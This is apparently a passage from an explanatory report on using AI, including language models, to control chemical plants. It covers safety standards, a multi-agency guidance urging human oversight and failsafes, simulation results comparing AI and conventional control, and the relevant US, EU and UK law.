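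The software part of the new edition adds requirements for regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change. This would be particularly useful for AI, since retraining can improve a model's behaviour in one situation and worsen it in another. IEC (2026) also lists clearer rules on formal methods and separate guidance on data-driven systems.

IEC 61511 has changed less. IEC's 2026 list still contains the 2016 edition with its 2017 amendment. That edition has no separate requirements for learned models. A company can still use AI in the basic control system, but the standard contains little guidance on using AI to run the trip itself.

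### The guidance from nine agencies

The most direct official advice on AI in plants is the December 2025 guidance from CISA and eight other agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It has four principles:

1. Understand AI. Companies should learn its particular risks and how the supplier developed it. They should also train staff to check its output, for example against a separate temperature or vibration sensor.
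2. Consider AI use in the OT domain. Companies should first ask whether established technology would do the job. They should control who uses their plant data, and require suppliers to tell them if an AI product might give improper advice or take inappropriate action.
3. Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks. Someone has to be responsible for each part of the system. Companies should test the AI away from the live plant, eventually with real hardware, and decide when to return to conventional control.
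4. Embed oversight and failsafe practices. Companies should list every AI component, record what each one does under its own identity, and plan how to bypass or replace it.

The agencies advise companies to limit the use of AI for active control without a human in the loop, because of concerns about safety and delays. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. For AI that changes control logic, they recommend requiring a person to step in at points triggered by a safety threshold or a separate sensor.

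They conclude more firmly that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in a plant. They reason that AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and that language models can generate plausible but false information.

The guidance is voluntary. BP and several security companies contributed to it. The agencies don't rule out active control by AI, nor do they define how much is too much. They concede that tools for explaining a model's decisions may not be good enough for industrial use. In its own summary, the NSA (2025) advises companies to add AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

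### The case for letting AI act

The benefits that companies report at Yokkaichi, Kawasaki and Fadhili depend on the AI acting often and without a person approving each command. An operator who had to approve each one would still be doing much of the old job.

Some process engineers also argue that safety could improve under what they call bounded autonomy, in which an AI may act by itself but only within strict limits. Alhazmi points out that operators still handle most situations that conventional automation cannot, and that poor handling of such situations is a major source of accidents. Emergency shutdowns carry risks too, so an AI that could steady the plant before one was triggered might prevent some accidents as well as lost production.

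In Alhazmi's simulated plant, Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort kept the average peak pressure at 2,774 kPa during the disturbances that tripped the simplest controllers, compared with 2,797 kPa under full conventional control. It did so by feeding in about 19% less raw material, so the extra margin came with lower production.

The same experiments also support the agencies' caution, because the models made many needless interventions and full conventional control matched Claude's record of no trips. Even if Claude's 39 runs had been independent, having no trips would be consistent with a true trip rate of about one in 14. The runs were not fully independent because they repeated 13 scenarios with different measurement noise.

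A larger test shows that counting trips can mislead. Alhazmi ran conventional systems through 64 further scenarios, three times each. A supervisor with nine fixed rules kept the plant running in 191 of 192 runs, slightly more than the 189 under full conventional control. But with the supervisor, the plant exceeded operating limits at an average of 39 time steps per run, compared with about three under full conventional control. The supervisor also intervened in 78 of the 135 runs that required no action. Alhazmi did not run the language models through these scenarios, so it is unknown how they would have performed.

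Alhazmi does not recommend unrestricted autonomy either. The proposed safeguards include a gate against needless interventions and a rule that the AI must keep a correct diagnosis unless new measurements contradict it.

Both sides want limits on the AI, separate safety equipment and a way back to conventional control, but they disagree about whether strict limits can replace a person's approval. The record at Yokkaichi suggests that they can when the AI controls only a few slow-moving valves whose worst settings the plant can survive. The evidence is much weaker for a language model that supervises a whole plant, and there is no comparable case for letting one rewrite control logic or make safety decisions.

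### What the law requires of chemical sites

A rocket company needs a government licence that covers its flight safety software, but chemical plants in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom generally do not need a specific licence to install an AI controller. The plants must still follow broader rules on accidents and, in some cases, cybersecurity.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
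|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing accidents | Process Safety Management standard and Risk Management Program | Seveso III Directive | COMAH Regulations |
| Safety report for a regulator to assess | Not generally | Yes, at the most hazardous sites | Yes, at the most hazardous sites |
| Cybersecurity | Mandatory at some sites, including many at ports | NIS2 Directive, at medium and large companies | Mainly through accident-prevention law |
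| Rules specific to AI | None for chemical plants | AI Act, for some products | None for chemical plants |

#### United States

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Process Safety Management standard applies to processes with large enough amounts of listed or flammable chemicals. Before a company changes the technology, equipment or procedures of such a process, it must record the technical basis for the change and its effect on safety. It must also update its procedures and train the affected staff. Replacing a part with an equivalent one is exempt, but connecting an AI to the cooling valve would probably not qualify.

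The company normally keeps this analysis in its own files and does not need approval to go ahead. If an accident could harm people outside the site, the Environmental Protection Agency's Risk Management Program adds further duties, including an analysis of the worst possible release.

Security law has a larger gap. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, the government used to approve security plans for about 3,200 high-risk sites, and those plans had to cover cyberattacks. Congress let the programme's legal authority expire on 28 July 2023 and had still not renewed it two years later. Unless Congress has renewed it since, which owners should check, CISA can offer advice and voluntary visits but cannot require a site to protect its controllers. Many chemical sites on the waterfront have separate duties under a Coast Guard cybersecurity rule that took effect in July 2025.

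#### European Union

The Seveso III Directive requires operators to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences. Operators of the most hazardous ("upper-tier") sites must also write a safety report that shows how they do this. They must review the report at least every five years, and before any change that could significantly affect major-accident hazards. An AI controller that could cause a runaway reaction would therefore belong in the report. Authorities must prohibit operation if the preventive measures are seriously deficient.

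Seveso counts dangerous substances in storage and those that could foreseeably form when a process goes out of control. It therefore covers runaway reactions better than a list of stored chemicals would, but it would not have helped with a reaction as unexpected as the second one at T2.

The NIS2 Directive covers the cybersecurity of medium and large companies that make or distribute chemicals. They must manage risks to their networks, including risks from suppliers, and give authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. Each member state puts the directive into its own law, so details and enforcement vary.

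The EU AI Act's strictest duties, which include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity, apply to "high-risk" AI. The high-risk category for critical infrastructure covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but not in chemical plants. An AI that protects a public power station could therefore fall into this category, while the same AI at a chemical plant would not.

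Some AI in chemical plants can still count as high-risk through product law, if it is a safety component of a product that certain EU laws require an outside body to assess. These laws include the rules on pressure equipment and on equipment for explosive atmospheres. A learned model inside a pressure-limiting device could qualify. A model that the plant's owner adds to an existing control system to adjust setpoints may not, because a plant that its owner assembles on site is generally not a product under these laws.

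The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Two other product laws may apply sooner or more widely. The Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires an outside assessment of machine-learning safety components whose behaviour can evolve. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for most hardware and software sold in the EU, including industrial controllers. Its main duties are due to apply from 11 December 2027. It would require a supplier to handle weaknesses in an AI product, but not to show that the product's commands suit a particular reactor.

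#### United Kingdom

The UK kept the Seveso approach after leaving the EU. Under the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations 2015, operators in Great Britain must take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents, and Northern Ireland has similar rules. Operators of upper-tier sites must also send the regulator a safety report, so the regulator can question an AI controller's limits and the evidence for them.

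The UK's 2018 regulations on network security cover sectors such as energy, transport and drinking water, but not chemicals. HSE examines the security of chemical plants' control systems in its work on major accidents. The UK has no equivalent of the EU AI Act, so the general duty to keep workers and the public safe applies to an AI controller as it does to a valve. This avoids the Act's distinction between a listed power station and an unlisted chemical plant. It also leaves much of the detail to operators and inspectors, and inspectors need to know enough about AI to challenge an operator's judgement.
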